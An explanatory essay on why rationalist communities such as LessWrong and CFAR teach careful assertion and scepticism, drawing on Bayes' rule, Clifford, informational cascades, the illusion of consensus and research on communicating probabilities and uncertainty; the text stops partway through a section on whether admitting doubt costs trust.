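# Why Rationalist Communities Teach Careful Assertion and Scepticism, and Whether the Training Improves Reasoning

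## The communities and the two habits they teach

The rationalist communities are a loose network of people who treat reasoning as a skill they can improve with practice. They meet mainly on LessWrong, a public forum and group blog, and also at local meetups and workshops. LessWrong's guide for new users defines one way of reasoning as more rational than another if it leads to true beliefs and good decisions more often, so a person can reason badly and still hold a true belief. This use of the word has little to do with the rationalism of Descartes or Leibniz, who held that reason can yield knowledge without help from the senses.

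Two of the habits the communities teach concern claims passed from person to person. Careful assertion means saying only what one has grounds for, and stating those grounds and one's degree of confidence. Scepticism about received claims means believing a claim only as far as the evidence supports it, whoever passed it on. Both belong to the practices that LessWrong's *Epistemic Hygiene* describes as meant to let accurate beliefs spread in a community and to contain inaccurate ones.

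### From a group blog to workshops

In November 2006, according to the EA Forum, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky launched a group blog, Overcoming Bias. *A Brief History of LessWrong* describes its theme as getting nearer to the truth when overconfidence, wishful thinking and other biases stand in the way. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky had earlier tried and failed to teach people Bayes' theorem, then found that research on AI safety was going more slowly than he wanted, and then decided to teach the reasoning skills he thought such research needed.

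By 2009 Yudkowsky had written about 700 posts, which readers call the Sequences, and early that year he founded LessWrong with those posts as its initial content. In 2014 he estimated that 60% of the Sequences were standard positions, 25% were ideas that a reader could find elsewhere with effort, and 15% were original. Activity on the site fell so far in 2015 and 2016 that some people declared it dead. It recovered after Oliver Habryka and a paid team rebuilt the site in 2017.

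The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) began teaching the habits in person. Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch founded it as a nonprofit in 2012, according to CFAR's *Mission*. CFAR (2025) counts about 60 workshops of four and a half days each between 2012 and early 2020. The workshops then stopped, and CFAR began inviting people to new ones in 2025. It lists 1,317 alumni, but far more people meet the habits in posts, comment threads and meetups. *Meetups Everywhere Spring 2026* (2026), a notice on Astral Codex Ten, a blog that many rationalists read, announced gatherings in more than 180 cities.

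The communities overlap heavily with effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Critch's page *The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR)* shows one reason for the overlap. One question Critch lists for CFAR is whether people could do more for the world by learning about biases such as scope insensitivity, the tendency to care hardly more about many victims than about a few.

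### Breaking the habits and keeping them

Suppose a neighbour tells Dana that the local bakery has rats, and Dana tells her colleagues that it has rats and that the council is about to shut it. She was not sceptical enough, since she fully believed the claim because a neighbour made it. She also failed to assert it carefully, because she stated it as fact without saying where she heard it and added the closure herself.

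In a second version of the morning, Dana asks the neighbour how she knows, and the neighbour says she saw a pest-control van outside the shop on Tuesday. That is some evidence of rats, but bakeries pay for routine visits, and the van could have come for the flats above the shop. At work, Dana says that her neighbour saw a pest-control van outside the bakery, that it may well have been routine, and that she would put the chance of rats at about one in six. Her colleagues now know what was seen, who saw it and how likely Dana thinks rats are. If one of them lives above the shop and called pest control about a wasps' nest, he can say so and stop the rumour.

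LessWrong gives similar advice. *Basics of Rationalist Discourse*, a set of guidelines reproduced in outline in a reader's compendium called *Less Wrong* (2020), tells writers to separate what they observed from what they inferred and to make clear roughly how confident they are. For listeners, the teachable skills that Yudkowsky lists in *Raising the Sanity Waterline* (2009) include rethinking matters for oneself "instead of just repeating things they heard". The two habits help each other. For example, Dana could weigh the rumour only once the neighbour had told her about the van.

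### Bayes' rule, and why a sceptic is not a cynic

Dana's "one in six" is a probability. Rationalists use probabilities to express degrees of belief in general, including about a single question of fact, such as whether this particular bakery has rats. The moderators of LessWrong suggest writing that something has a chance of 1% or lower where most people would write that it is extremely unlikely. Two people can agree that something is "extremely unlikely" and mean quite different things, which is harder to do with 1%.

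Evidence for a hypothesis, in the same vocabulary, is any observation that one is more likely to make if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule determines how far an observation should move a belief. It is easiest to use with odds, where 1 to 19 means one chance in twenty:

Odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. (The rule follows from the usual form of Bayes' theorem. Write the theorem once for the hypothesis and once for its negation, divide one by the other, and the overall probability of the observation cancels.) Say that one bakery in twenty has rats, and that in a given week a passer-by would see a pest-control van at 60% of the bakeries with rats and at 15% of those without:

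Before: odds of 1 to 19, or 5%. Likelihood ratio: 60% ÷ 15% = 4.
After: odds of 4 to 19, or about 17%.

These numbers are invented, as they nearly always will be in daily life. The rule is still useful because, to apply it, Dana has to ask how often a van would turn up at a clean bakery, which she failed to ask the first time. If vans turn up at clean bakeries just as often, the ratio is 1 and the van is no evidence of rats. The starting odds matter too. Because so few bakeries had rats to begin with, even an observation four times as likely at a bakery with rats as at a clean one leaves Dana well short of even odds.

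The odds form also makes it easy to distinguish scepticism from cynicism and contrarianism, which can look like it. A cynic assumes that people who make claims are gossiping or have something to sell, and so gives anything the neighbour says a ratio of about 1 before hearing what she saw. A contrarian counts a claim's popularity against it, and so becomes surer that the bakery is clean as more people say it has rats. That would be correct only if false claims were more likely to become popular than true ones. This may hold for some kinds of rumour, but one would have to show it. Both have settled on a response before looking at the evidence, whereas a sceptic who learns that a health inspector found droppings in the flour store should quickly come to believe that the bakery has rats.

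CFAR lists among its questions how to strike a balance "between skepticism and credulity". Here "skepticism" must mean something like reluctance to believe, which a person can have too much of. Scepticism in the sense of matching belief to evidence seems hard to overdo.

Contrarianism is probably the more likely mistake for a rationalist. LessWrong's moderators seek out people who are "not afraid to reach weird conclusions if the arguments seem valid", and *Elements of Rationalist Discourse* recommends being a fair bit more willing to consider nonstandard beliefs. Readers can consider a belief without adopting it, and the same guidelines tell them to ask what evidence they have that each alternative hypothesis is false. But where people admire strange conclusions, someone will be tempted to reach them in order to be admired.

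### Older statements of the same ideas

Most of this appeared in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), an essay by the mathematician William Clifford. He imagined a shipowner who has doubts about an old ship full of emigrants but knows that an overhaul would be expensive. The owner reminds himself that the ship has come home from many voyages, trusts in Providence, and talks himself into sincere confidence. When the ship sinks, he collects the insurance. Clifford held him guilty of the deaths and added that he would have been just as guilty had the ship arrived safely, because what matters is how he came to believe it was safe. LessWrong's definition of rationality also concerns the process of reasoning but, unlike Clifford's verdict, is not a moral judgement.

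Clifford concluded that believing something without enough evidence is wrong "always, everywhere, and for anyone". To someone who pleaded that he was too busy to study the evidence, Clifford replied that he should then have no time to believe. Clifford denied that this rule leads to universal doubt, even though nobody can test a hundredth part of what they rely on. He argued that well-tested principles survive testing, and that it is often a duty to act on probabilities before the evidence justifies belief. Degrees of belief make this point easier to state. Clifford wrote as though evidence either suffices for belief or does not. Dana doesn't need that threshold, because at 17% she can skip the bakery this week without believing in the rats.

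Clifford also argued that the two habits are connected. If I am careless about what I believe, my friends learn that they need not be careful about what they tell me, and I end up surrounded by falsehoods that I helped encourage. He offered no evidence for this beyond its plausibility, but if he was right, credulity harms other people as well as oneself.

In 1942, the sociologist Robert Merton described "organised scepticism" as one of the norms of science as an institution. Under this norm, scientists suspend judgement and examine every claim by the same logical and empirical standards, whatever authority supports it. This can work even if individual scientists are as gullible as anyone else, as long as colleagues check their work.

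The physicist Richard Feynman spoke mainly about assertion. In *Cargo Cult Science*, a graduation address at the California Institute of Technology, Feynman (1974) asked scientists to report everything that might make their results invalid, including facts that disagree with their theory. He thought they should do more than avoid false statements, and gave the example of an advertisement that said Wesson Oil does not soak through food. This was true, but no oil soaks through food at a certain temperature, and every oil does at another, including Wesson Oil. The advertisers had used a true sentence to imply, falsely, that their oil was special.

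Feynman also told a story about physicists deferring to an accepted number. Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron and got a value slightly too low, because he had the wrong figure for the viscosity of air. Later measurements were each a little higher than the last, until they settled at the right value. Feynman said that physicists who got a number far above Millikan's looked for a mistake and found some reason to discard it, while those who got a number close to his did not look so hard. Checking unwelcome results more strictly than welcome ones was enough to keep a wrong figure in use for years, without anyone needing to lie.

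### Bias, and how to tell whether a course has reduced it

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made errors of this sort a subject for experiments. In a 1974 paper, they argued that people judge uncertain matters by rules of thumb, or heuristics, which usually work well but sometimes fail in predictable ways. In one experiment, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median answer was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65, even though the wheel was obviously irrelevant to the question.

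A cognitive bias is a systematic tendency in judgement, like this one, that often leads to error. Averaging many answers tends to cancel random errors, but not systematic ones, because they lean the same way. Critch names research in the line of Kahneman and Tversky as a basis of CFAR's workshops, and CFAR warns that biases still influence people who know about them. A lecture on the wheel of fortune may therefore do little good. Debiasing is any attempt to reduce a bias, whether by training people or by changing how they make a decision. Someone worried about being influenced by an irrelevant number could practise resisting it, or could write down an estimate before anyone else mentions a figure.

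Comparing graduates of a debiasing course with other people is not enough to show that the course worked, because people who give up several days for a workshop on reasoning were probably unusual before they arrived. In a randomised trial, researchers assign people by chance either to the course or to a control group that gets nothing or something else. Any later difference between the groups is then due to the difference in treatment, apart from chance variation.

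Researchers usually report that difference as an effect size, written d or g: the gap between the two groups' averages, in standard deviations, where the standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread. If scores on a reasoning test have a standard deviation of 10 points and the trained group averages 3 points more, d is 0.3. With scores that follow the usual bell curve, the average trained person would then do better than about 62% of untrained people. (The g version corrects a slight exaggeration in small samples.)

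Students who score well at the end of a course may have learnt only to spot the trick in one type of puzzle, so researchers also test for transfer, the use of a trained skill on problems or in settings unlike those of the training. The gain may also fade, so they test again after weeks or months for retention, which is whether the gain lasts.

In *Raising the Sanity Waterline*, Yudkowsky sketched a test of reasoning training. A teacher gives a course in general reasoning and never mentions religion. Five years later, someone surveys the students and a control group to see how many have lost their faith. The test is demanding because the delay is long and the outcome is far from anything in the lessons. Its weakness is that it counts students as successes when they reach a conclusion the teacher already holds, so it would persuade only people who agree that good reasoning leads to that conclusion.

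### Sound habits and teachable habits

The two habits can be sound in principle even if teaching them doesn't change how people reason. We can largely judge their soundness by argument, since Bayes' theorem can be proved and the fault in Dana's first report is clear without an experiment. But we can learn very little from argument about whether teaching them works. Yudkowsky's early pupils did not learn to use Bayes' theorem, even though the theorem is true. A course can also change its students and still harm them, if it makes them cynical.

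In a 1974 address, Feynman regretted that no course he knew of specifically taught scientific integrity, and that teachers just hoped their students would catch on "by osmosis". The rationalist communities set out to teach it deliberately, along with a good deal else. But Feynman also complained in that address about schools that kept using methods of teaching reading and mathematics without knowing whether they worked, and rationality workshops are open to the same complaint. Some rationalists acknowledge this. The *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025), run sixteen years after the site began, gives as one reason for the survey that its organiser was "madly, ravenously curious what works and what doesn't" for making people more rational, and wanted to know what members thought that would even mean.

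## How careless claims spread, and why the habits might stop them

Clifford thought that credulous people harm their neighbours as well as themselves. LessWrong's version of this idea comes from *The ethic of hand-washing and community epistemic practice* (2009), a post by Steve Rayhawk and Anna Salamon (later a co-founder of CFAR). The post begins with a theory about how cholera evolves. A strain that multiplies fast makes more copies of itself but leaves its host too ill to go out. Where sewage gets into the drinking water, such a strain can spread even from people in bed, so cholera evolves to be deadlier. Where the water is clean, cholera spreads only through hosts well enough to meet others, so it becomes milder.

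The theory has critics, as the post acknowledged. Salamon and Rayhawk wondered whether something similar happens to ideas. A religion that parents pass to their children does better if its believers raise more children. An idea that spreads by radio or newspaper may do well even if its believers fare badly. They asked whether anyone had data on this.

Salamon and Rayhawk wanted habits of epistemic hygiene to be as simple as hand-washing, which people do without knowing whether there is anything on their hands. They wanted the habits to work even when the people passing on true and false beliefs "don't know which is which". People can follow the rule "Say where you got it" whether a claim is true or false, but "Don't repeat falsehoods" doesn't work this way, because someone who believes a falsehood can't tell that the rule applies.

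Ordinary honesty isn't enough either, as Dana was sincere when she told her colleagues that the bakery had rats. Salamon and Rayhawk saw little reason to expect sincere but carelessly formed opinions to tend towards the truth. They thought it more useful to be honest about one's evidence and what actually caused the belief.

They also considered a much stricter rule, to pass on only what one has verified oneself. This might get rid of ideas that survive mainly because many people already hold them, such as Aristotle's physics in the Middle Ages. But they thought it would rule out far too much, since nobody can check more than a tiny share of what they believe. They preferred to separate impressions, which rest only on evidence one has verified oneself, from beliefs, which also take account of other people's impressions. The idea came from Rolf Nelson. In *Naming beliefs*, Finney (2008) had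 reported Nelson's complaint that we have no good word for what we would believe if other people's disagreement had not persuaded us.

Suppose a doctor examines a rash and thinks it is eczema, but two colleagues she trusts have each examined it and say it is psoriasis. Her own impression is still eczema, but she may sensibly come to believe it is psoriasis. If she reports only her belief, the next doctor hears three opinions for psoriasis, even though one of the three examinations pointed to eczema.

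The post also suggested giving people status for changing their minds on good evidence, and taking care not to push them into defending whatever they said first. But Salamon and Rayhawk wanted a less Orwellian name than "epistemic hygiene", and wondered whether instincts about purity were too powerful to use safely. I think the worry about purity is fair, since disgust at a belief can easily become disgust at the people who hold it.

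### Counting one source five times

Suppose a source is right 70% of the time about yes-or-no questions, and you start at even odds on some claim. The source reports that the claim is true. It would do so 70% of the time if the claim were true and 30% of the time if it were false, so the likelihood ratio is 7 to 3. Now five people tell you the claim. If each of them had looked into it independently and was right 70% of the time, you would multiply the ratio by itself:

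One report gives odds of 7 to 3, or a probability of 70%. Five independent reports give odds of (7/3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, which is a probability of nearly 99%.

But if all five are repeating that one source, and would have repeated it whether or not it was right, you still have only one report, and your confidence should be 70%. Someone who counts them as five independent reports will expect to be wrong in about one in seventy such cases, but will actually be wrong in three out of ten.

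Most people who repeat claims fall in between. Suppose a colleague passes on every true claim from this source but drops half of the false ones. Hearing the claim from her then doubles the odds that it is true to 14 to 3, a probability of 82%. The more likely she is to drop a false claim, the more her repeating a claim raises the odds that it is true.

One expert cited repeatedly can persuade people almost as much as several different experts. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, gave 240 American adults invented news articles about Japan's economy. Some people read four articles that predicted growth, each citing a different expert, and one that disagreed. Others read the same mix, but all four optimistic articles cited the same expert. A control group read one article on each side. On a scale from 0 to 100, agreement that the economy would grow was 15 points higher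 than in the control group when the articles cited four experts, and 13 points higher when they cited one expert four times.

Readers may have had some reason to trust the extra articles if they assumed that each journalist had vetted the expert. To rule this out, Yousif and colleagues repeated the experiment with essays by students, who lacked the expertise to vet anything. The gap between four sources and one shrank to a single point. Participants could generally identify the sources they had seen, so forgetfulness doesn't explain the illusion. It appeared even in people who had just said that independent sources were more believable.

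The effect has limits. In the same series of experiments, people discounted repetition when the claim was about something a witness could see directly. Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, showed people up to ten mock social media posts in favour of genetically modified crops. After four posts, people's confidence was about the same whether the posts cited different experts or the same one. After that, confidence kept rising among people who saw new experts and levelled off among people who kept seeing the same one. So people seem to notice eventually, but four repetitions are enough for a rumour to take hold in an office.

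### How sensible people can lose their evidence

The five repeaters had no evidence of their own. In 1992, two papers showed that a group can reach the wrong conclusion even when everyone has some evidence, reasons correctly and wants the right answer.

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, imagined 100 people choosing in turn between two restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out thinking it 51% likely that A is better. Each person also has a private tip, and the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine of them favour B, but the one person with a tip for A chooses first and goes there. The second person infers that the first had a tip for A. This cancels her own tip for B, so she falls back on the 51% and also goes to A. She would have gone there whatever her tip was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position she was. All 100 end up at A,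 although their tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, gave the phenomenon its name. A person is in an informational cascade when the best choice, given what others have done, no longer depends on the person's own information. A later survey, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, walks through a simple version. Let the restaurants start level, and let each tip be right 70% of the time:

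1. Ann follows her tip.
2. Bob sees where Ann went and so knows her tip. If his own tip agrees, he joins her. If it disagrees, the two tips cancel, and the model assumes that he then follows his own. Either way, his choice reveals his tip.
3. If Ann and Bob went to different restaurants, Carol is back where Ann started. If both went to A, Carol goes to A even with a tip for B, because two tips outweigh one.
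4. Once Carol ignores her tip, her choice adds nothing to what people know. Everyone behind her faces the same decision and copies it.

Ann and Bob are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Otherwise they split, and the next pair starts afresh. So the group settles on the worse restaurant with probability 0.09 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09), or about 16%. In the 1992 version, a person whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin. Bob's choice is then a less reliable sign of his tip, and the chance of a wrong cascade rises to about 25%. If 100 people pooled their tips and went with the majority, they would almost never be wrong.

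This is the best theoretical argument I know for careful assertion. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare the model with one that differs only in that people can see the tips behind each other's choices as well as the choices themselves. In that second model, the evidence keeps accumulating, and people far enough down the queue are almost certain to choose correctly.

Stating a degree of confidence also helps. The survey explains that cascades usually don't form if people can choose from a continuous range of actions, because small differences in belief then show up in what they do. Stating a probability is such an action. After Ann and Bob have both gone to A, Carol will go there whatever her tip. But she should say she is 93% sure of A if her tip favours A, and only 70% sure if it favours B, so the next person can work out her tip from the number.

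That works because everyone in the model knows who saw what. If three people at a party each tell you they are 84% sure, you can't tell whether they have six different tips between them or the same two unless you also ask for their grounds.

The models also support keeping one's own impression separate from other people's views. Banerjee showed that people who did not yet know their place in the queue might all agree to stop the first few from seeing each other's choices. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggested that it may be wise not to tell a doctor giving a second opinion what the first doctor thought. A doctor who reports her own impression separately also gives others an independent opinion, as long as hearing her colleagues hasn't already influenced it.

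Because a cascade rests on so little evidence, it should also be easy to break. In the 1992 model, a public signal weaker than one person's private tip can be enough to break one, even after millions have joined. The paper gives a possible example from a New Mexico village. The share of farmers growing a high-yielding hybrid corn rose from nothing in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% two years later, after the villagers decided that it tasted worse.

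Laboratory results only partly fit the theory. Anderson and Holt (1997) paid people to guess in turn which of two urns the experimenters were drawing from. When the early guesses made it rational for people to ignore their own draws, cascades usually formed. But Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, found that "follow your own signal" explained their participants' behaviour much better than Bayes' rule did.

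*Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combined 13 such experiments. The average player went against their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1, although anything above even odds would have justified it. A reanalysis by Ziegelmeyer and colleagues (2013) found a smaller error of the same kind. The error costs players money but helps those who come after them, because a player who sticks to their own signal reveals it.

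But cascades may be harder to stop than the theory predicts. In the experiment in *Fragility of information cascades*, better-informed people whose own evidence contradicted the crowd broke only a third of the cascades. Perhaps a long run of agreement looks like strong evidence even to someone who could work out that it isn't.

### Does understanding a claim mean believing it?

So far, we have assumed that listeners weigh each claim, even if badly, before accepting it. *Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (Gilbert, Krull and Malone, 1990) suggests that they may not. Descartes held that we first understand a statement and then decide whether to accept or reject it. Spinoza held that we accept a statement in the act of understanding it, and only afterwards, with further effort, reject it if it seems false. The two accounts predict the same result unless something interrupts the listener. In that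 case, Spinoza's account predicts that the listener will take false statements for true ones, but not true statements for false ones.

Gilbert and colleagues tested this on 35 students with a fake lesson in the Hopi language. A screen showed statements containing made-up words, such as "A twyrin is a doctor", usually followed by the word "true" or "false". On some trials, a tone sounded just after the verdict appeared, and the students had to press a button. Later they had to say which statements had been true. The interruption made no real difference for true statements, which students identified correctly 55% of the time without it and 58% with it. For false statements, it reduced correct identification from 55% to 35%.

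The fall is less dramatic than it looks, because the students could also answer that they had received no information or had never seen the statement, so not every wrong answer was "true". The share of false statements that they remembered as true rose from 21% to 33%, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A habit of guessing "true" doesn't seem to explain the rise, because students who misjudged a statement they had never seen called it false more often than true.

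A follow-up by Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone, *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993), moved the question to a decision with more at stake. People read crime reports in which the colour of the text showed which statements were false, and then recommended prison terms. Some also had to watch for the digit 5 in a stream of numbers. Yudkowsky's *Do We Believe Everything We’re Told?* gives the averages:

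| | False statements made the crime sound worse | False statements excused the crime |
|---|---|---|
| Distracted readers | 11.15 years | 5.83 years |
| Undistracted readers | 7.03 years | 6.03 years |

Yudkowsky drew the moral that we should be more careful about exposing ourselves to unreliable information, especially while doing something else.

Later experiments narrowed the finding. Nobody can judge from general knowledge whether a twyrin is a doctor, so Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2009) used statements that participants knew enough to judge. They found that people could reject false ones efficiently even when distracted. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) pointed out that learning that a twyrin is *not* a doctor tells you almost nothing. When they used statements whose falsehood was informative, interruption no longer made people forget that the statements were false. So Spinoza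 was probably wrong about statements in general. The risk seems greatest when a distracted person hears something they cannot judge, as often happens with gossip.

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier goes further in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He argues that we evolved ways of checking what people tell us, because if listeners believed whatever they heard, speakers would exploit them, and over evolutionary time it would stop being worth listening. We compare what we hear with what we already believe, and we keep track of who is competent and who means well. On this view, people fail more often by rejecting good information than by accepting bad information.

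Weizsäcker's players, who gave their own signal too much weight, behaved as Mercier would expect. Yousif's readers did not, since they gave one expert the weight of four. The two results are compatible because the players had evidence of their own to defend, whereas the readers probably had no view about the Japanese economy and just had to add up what others said. Someone can be stubborn about what they have seen and still be bad at noticing that several reports come from one source. If so, a course that only tells people to doubt more will make their stubbornness worse. It would do better to teach them to ask where each person got their information.

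### Passing on what one cannot check

Clifford, too, admitted that people can't test most of what they rely on. You know your date of birth only because other people told you, so a rule against passing on anything unverified would stop you from putting it on a form.

The rule would also block ideas that nobody can test without help. The physicists who proposed the Higgs boson in 1964 could not check whether it existed. Checking took a vast accelerator, thousands of colleagues and almost fifty years, and nobody would have built the accelerator if the physicists had kept quiet. Kaj Sotala's list of possible norms, *What epistemic hygiene norms should there be?*, includes the rule but marks it as problematic because one person can verify so little.

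The usual reply is to label the claim when passing it on. One commenter on Sotala's list observed that a person who says "I heard from so-and-so that..." has not, strictly, passed on an unverified idea. Dana can vouch for what her neighbour told her even though she can't vouch for the rats. Some languages build such labels into their grammar. In Eastern Pomo, a language of northern California, a verb takes one of four endings, depending on whether the speaker knows something directly, sensed it other than by sight, inferred it or heard it from someone else.

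In *Comment on 'The ethic of hand-washing and community epistemic practice'*, Hanson thought that marking direct and indirect evidence was the post's most promising suggestion, but asked where to draw the line. Suppose one person looked something up in an encyclopedia last week, and another vaguely remembers doing so years ago. I don't think we need to decide whether these are impressions or beliefs. Each person can just say what happened, because "I looked it up last week" gives a listener more information than either word.

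A label can also stop agreement from being counted twice. Under one norm on Sotala's list, which he credits to Salamon, people who agree with a claim say whether they have independent evidence for it or merely found the speaker's evidence convincing. All five repeaters in the worked example would then say, "I only know because Sam told me," and anyone listening could go back to 7 to 3. A commenter mentions a related proposal by Salamon and Rayhawk, to share likelihood ratios instead of final beliefs. If Dana and a colleague each say 17%, a listener can't tell how much of that comes from the van and how much from the background rate of rats in bakeries. But if Dana says that the van multiplied her odds of rats by four, the listener can apply that to their own starting odds and count the van once.

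Labels can also let people share hunches. *Public beliefs vs. Private beliefs* suggests distinguishing claims that you think anyone who examined the evidence should accept from claims that rest on reasons you can't fully show. You should be ready to defend a public claim in open debate. When you make a private claim, you are only telling people what you think, not asking them to agree. A physicist could present an untested idea as a private claim without misleading anyone.

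Labels help only if listeners take them into account. Yousif's readers could see that four articles cited the same expert, but still gave them almost as much weight as four independent sources. According to Connor Desai and colleagues, an earlier experiment found that independent sources persuaded people more, but only when the researchers strongly emphasised their independence. A name mentioned in passing may therefore not be enough for Dana's colleagues. If three of them heard the story from the same neighbour, someone should say so explicitly.

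## Stating a claim so that others can weigh it

Someone who hears about the rats needs to know more than where the story came from. In *Reasoning Transparency*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2017) starts from the question that readers bring to any analysis, which is how far it should change their minds. To answer that, they need to know how sure the author is of each major claim and what supports it. Duncan Sabien's *Basics of Rationalist Discourse* and Rob Bensinger's *Elements of Rationalist Discourse* give similar advice for conversation. Between them, the three texts recommend five steps:

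1. Separate what you observed from what you inferred.
2. State how confident you are.
3. Make the claim specific enough to be wrong.
4. Show your grounds.
5. Say what would change your mind.

### One sentence, rewritten five times

Suppose Priya writes on a residents' forum, "The bus lane is killing the high street." She has seen some empty shops, so her first rewrite is, "Three shops on the high street have closed since the bus lane opened in March. I think the lane is driving customers away." A neighbour who doubts the second sentence can still accept the first. Sabien similarly rewrites "Keto works", a claim about a low-carbohydrate diet, as an account of what the speaker ate, for how long, and the eight pounds they lost.

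Next, Priya adds how confident she is: "I'm about 70% sure that the lane is driving customers away." If she has no number in mind, she can ask herself what odds she would accept in a bet. Sabien suggests asking other people this question.

But "driving customers away" could mean two customers or half of them. For the third step she writes that, between last spring and this one, takings fell by at least five percentage points more on the high street than on Mill Road, which has no bus lane. A more specific claim is often less certain, and she is only 50% sure of this one, because the lane could be costing the shops only 2% of their trade.

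Then she gives her grounds. She counted the closures herself, and the owner of the shoe shop told her that trade fell by a fifth once people couldn't park outside. She doesn't know why the other two shops closed. Muehlhauser lists about eighteen kinds of support that a claim can have, from careful study of research one is qualified to assess down to a vague impression. Even weak support is worth admitting to, as he does when he introduces a claim about sleep monitors in one of his reports with "Supposedly (I haven't checked)".

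Finally, she says what would change her mind. Rationalists call such a consideration a crux, and Bensinger advises people to concentrate on cruxes when they disagree. The whole post now reads:

> Three shops on the high street have closed since the bus lane opened in March. I think the lane is driving customers away. I'd say there's a 50% chance that, between last spring and this one, takings fell at least five percentage points more here than on Mill Road, which has no bus lane. I counted the closures myself, and the owner of the shoe shop told me she lost a fifth of her trade once people couldn't park outside. I don't know why the other two closed. If they gave notice before March, I'd lower that chance to 35%.

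Readers could only agree or argue with the original sentence. Now they can count the empty shops, talk to the shoe seller, ask the landlord when the other tenants gave notice, and compare takings on the two streets if the traders will share them. They can also see that Priya doesn't say how many shops close in an ordinary half-year. If three usually do, the closures are hardly evidence against the bus lane.

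Nobody will expand every claim from one sentence to six. Sabien asks people to be ready to take most of these steps when someone requests it, and Muehlhauser reserves them for the claims that matter most to a conclusion. His extreme example is a review of the Against Malaria Foundation by the charity evaluator GiveWell. It has 125 endnotes, and he thinks that much documentation would not be worth the effort for most analysts. Open Philanthropy likewise says in *How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* that it does not aim to explain the reasoning behind every decision.

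An easier method, which many writers on LessWrong use, is to begin a post with a line labelled "Epistemic status". It might read, "Written in an afternoon. Confident about the history, guessing about the economics." Readers then know how much work went into the post and which parts to be suspicious of. A vaguer note, such as "fairly confident", is less useful because a long post usually contains some claims that are nearly certain and others that are guesses.

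### Percentages and words for them

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that Cuban exiles could topple Fidel Castro at about 30%. They told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean the odds were good. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tell this story in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, then ask how much information forecasters lose when they use broad categories instead of numbers.

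Friedman and colleagues used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers had made about world events between 2011 and 2015. They rounded each probability to the middle of a category. With two categories, for example, everything below 50% became 25%. They then measured how much the rounding increased the forecasts' average squared error. Squared error is the gap between the stated probability and what happened, multiplied by itself. The table shows the average increase.

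| Forecasts rounded to | All forecasters | Untrained people working alone | Superforecasters (the top 2% each year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two categories, as with "we judge that" | 31% | 15% | 562% |
| Three: low, moderate and high confidence | 12% | 6% | 236% |
| Seven equal categories | 1.9% | 0.5% | 40% |
| Seven official US intelligence phrases | 0.7% | 0.5% | 6% |

The figures for superforecasters are so large partly because their original errors were tiny. Someone who gives a 2% chance to an event that doesn't happen has a squared error of 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 25% raises the error to 0.0625, about 156 times as large.

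For most people, then, nearly all the loss of accuracy comes from using only two or three categories. Seven well-chosen phrases would serve them almost as well as percentages, if readers understood each phrase as the writer meant it. Friedman and colleagues had to assume this, because their forecasters gave numbers, which the researchers then rounded. The forecasts were also about events that were, on average, only 76 days from being settled.

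Readers do not take the phrases as writers mean them. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers meant by words such as "likely". When people saw only the words, their ranges overlapped the official ones by 32% on average. Adding a link to a table of definitions raised the overlap to only 39%, and fewer than half the people given the link clicked on it. Putting the official range in brackets after the word raised the overlap to 66%.

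The official definitions differ too. "Likely" means 55–80% in the American guidelines. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, it means 60–90% to NATO and 66–100% to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

Experts may also disagree about what a word they use at work means. Ebert, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, asked 19 professional forecasters in Scotland how many slopes out of 100 would avalanche if triggering was "likely". The answers ran from 8 to 64, and ten forecasters said 50 or fewer. Ebert and colleagues suggest that when an event is rare and deadly, even a 10% chance may seem high enough to call likely. A walker who reads the word in a forecast can't tell which forecaster wrote it, so printing the number beside it would help.

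### Whether admitting doubt costs trust

People may keep their uncertainty to themselves because they expect to lose credibility by admitting it. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) gave people short texts containing a figure, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Some readers saw only the figure, while others also saw a range or a statement that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

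Across four online experiments with 4,249 people, adding a range slightly lowered trust in the figure (d = 0.15) and had almost no effect on trust in its source (d = 0.03). The sentence lowered both by more (d = 0.55 and 0.21). In a fifth experiment, on the live BBC News website, a range around the unemployment rate had no detectable effect on either kind of trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports much the same pattern among 10,519 people in 12 countries, using a statistic about Covid-19.

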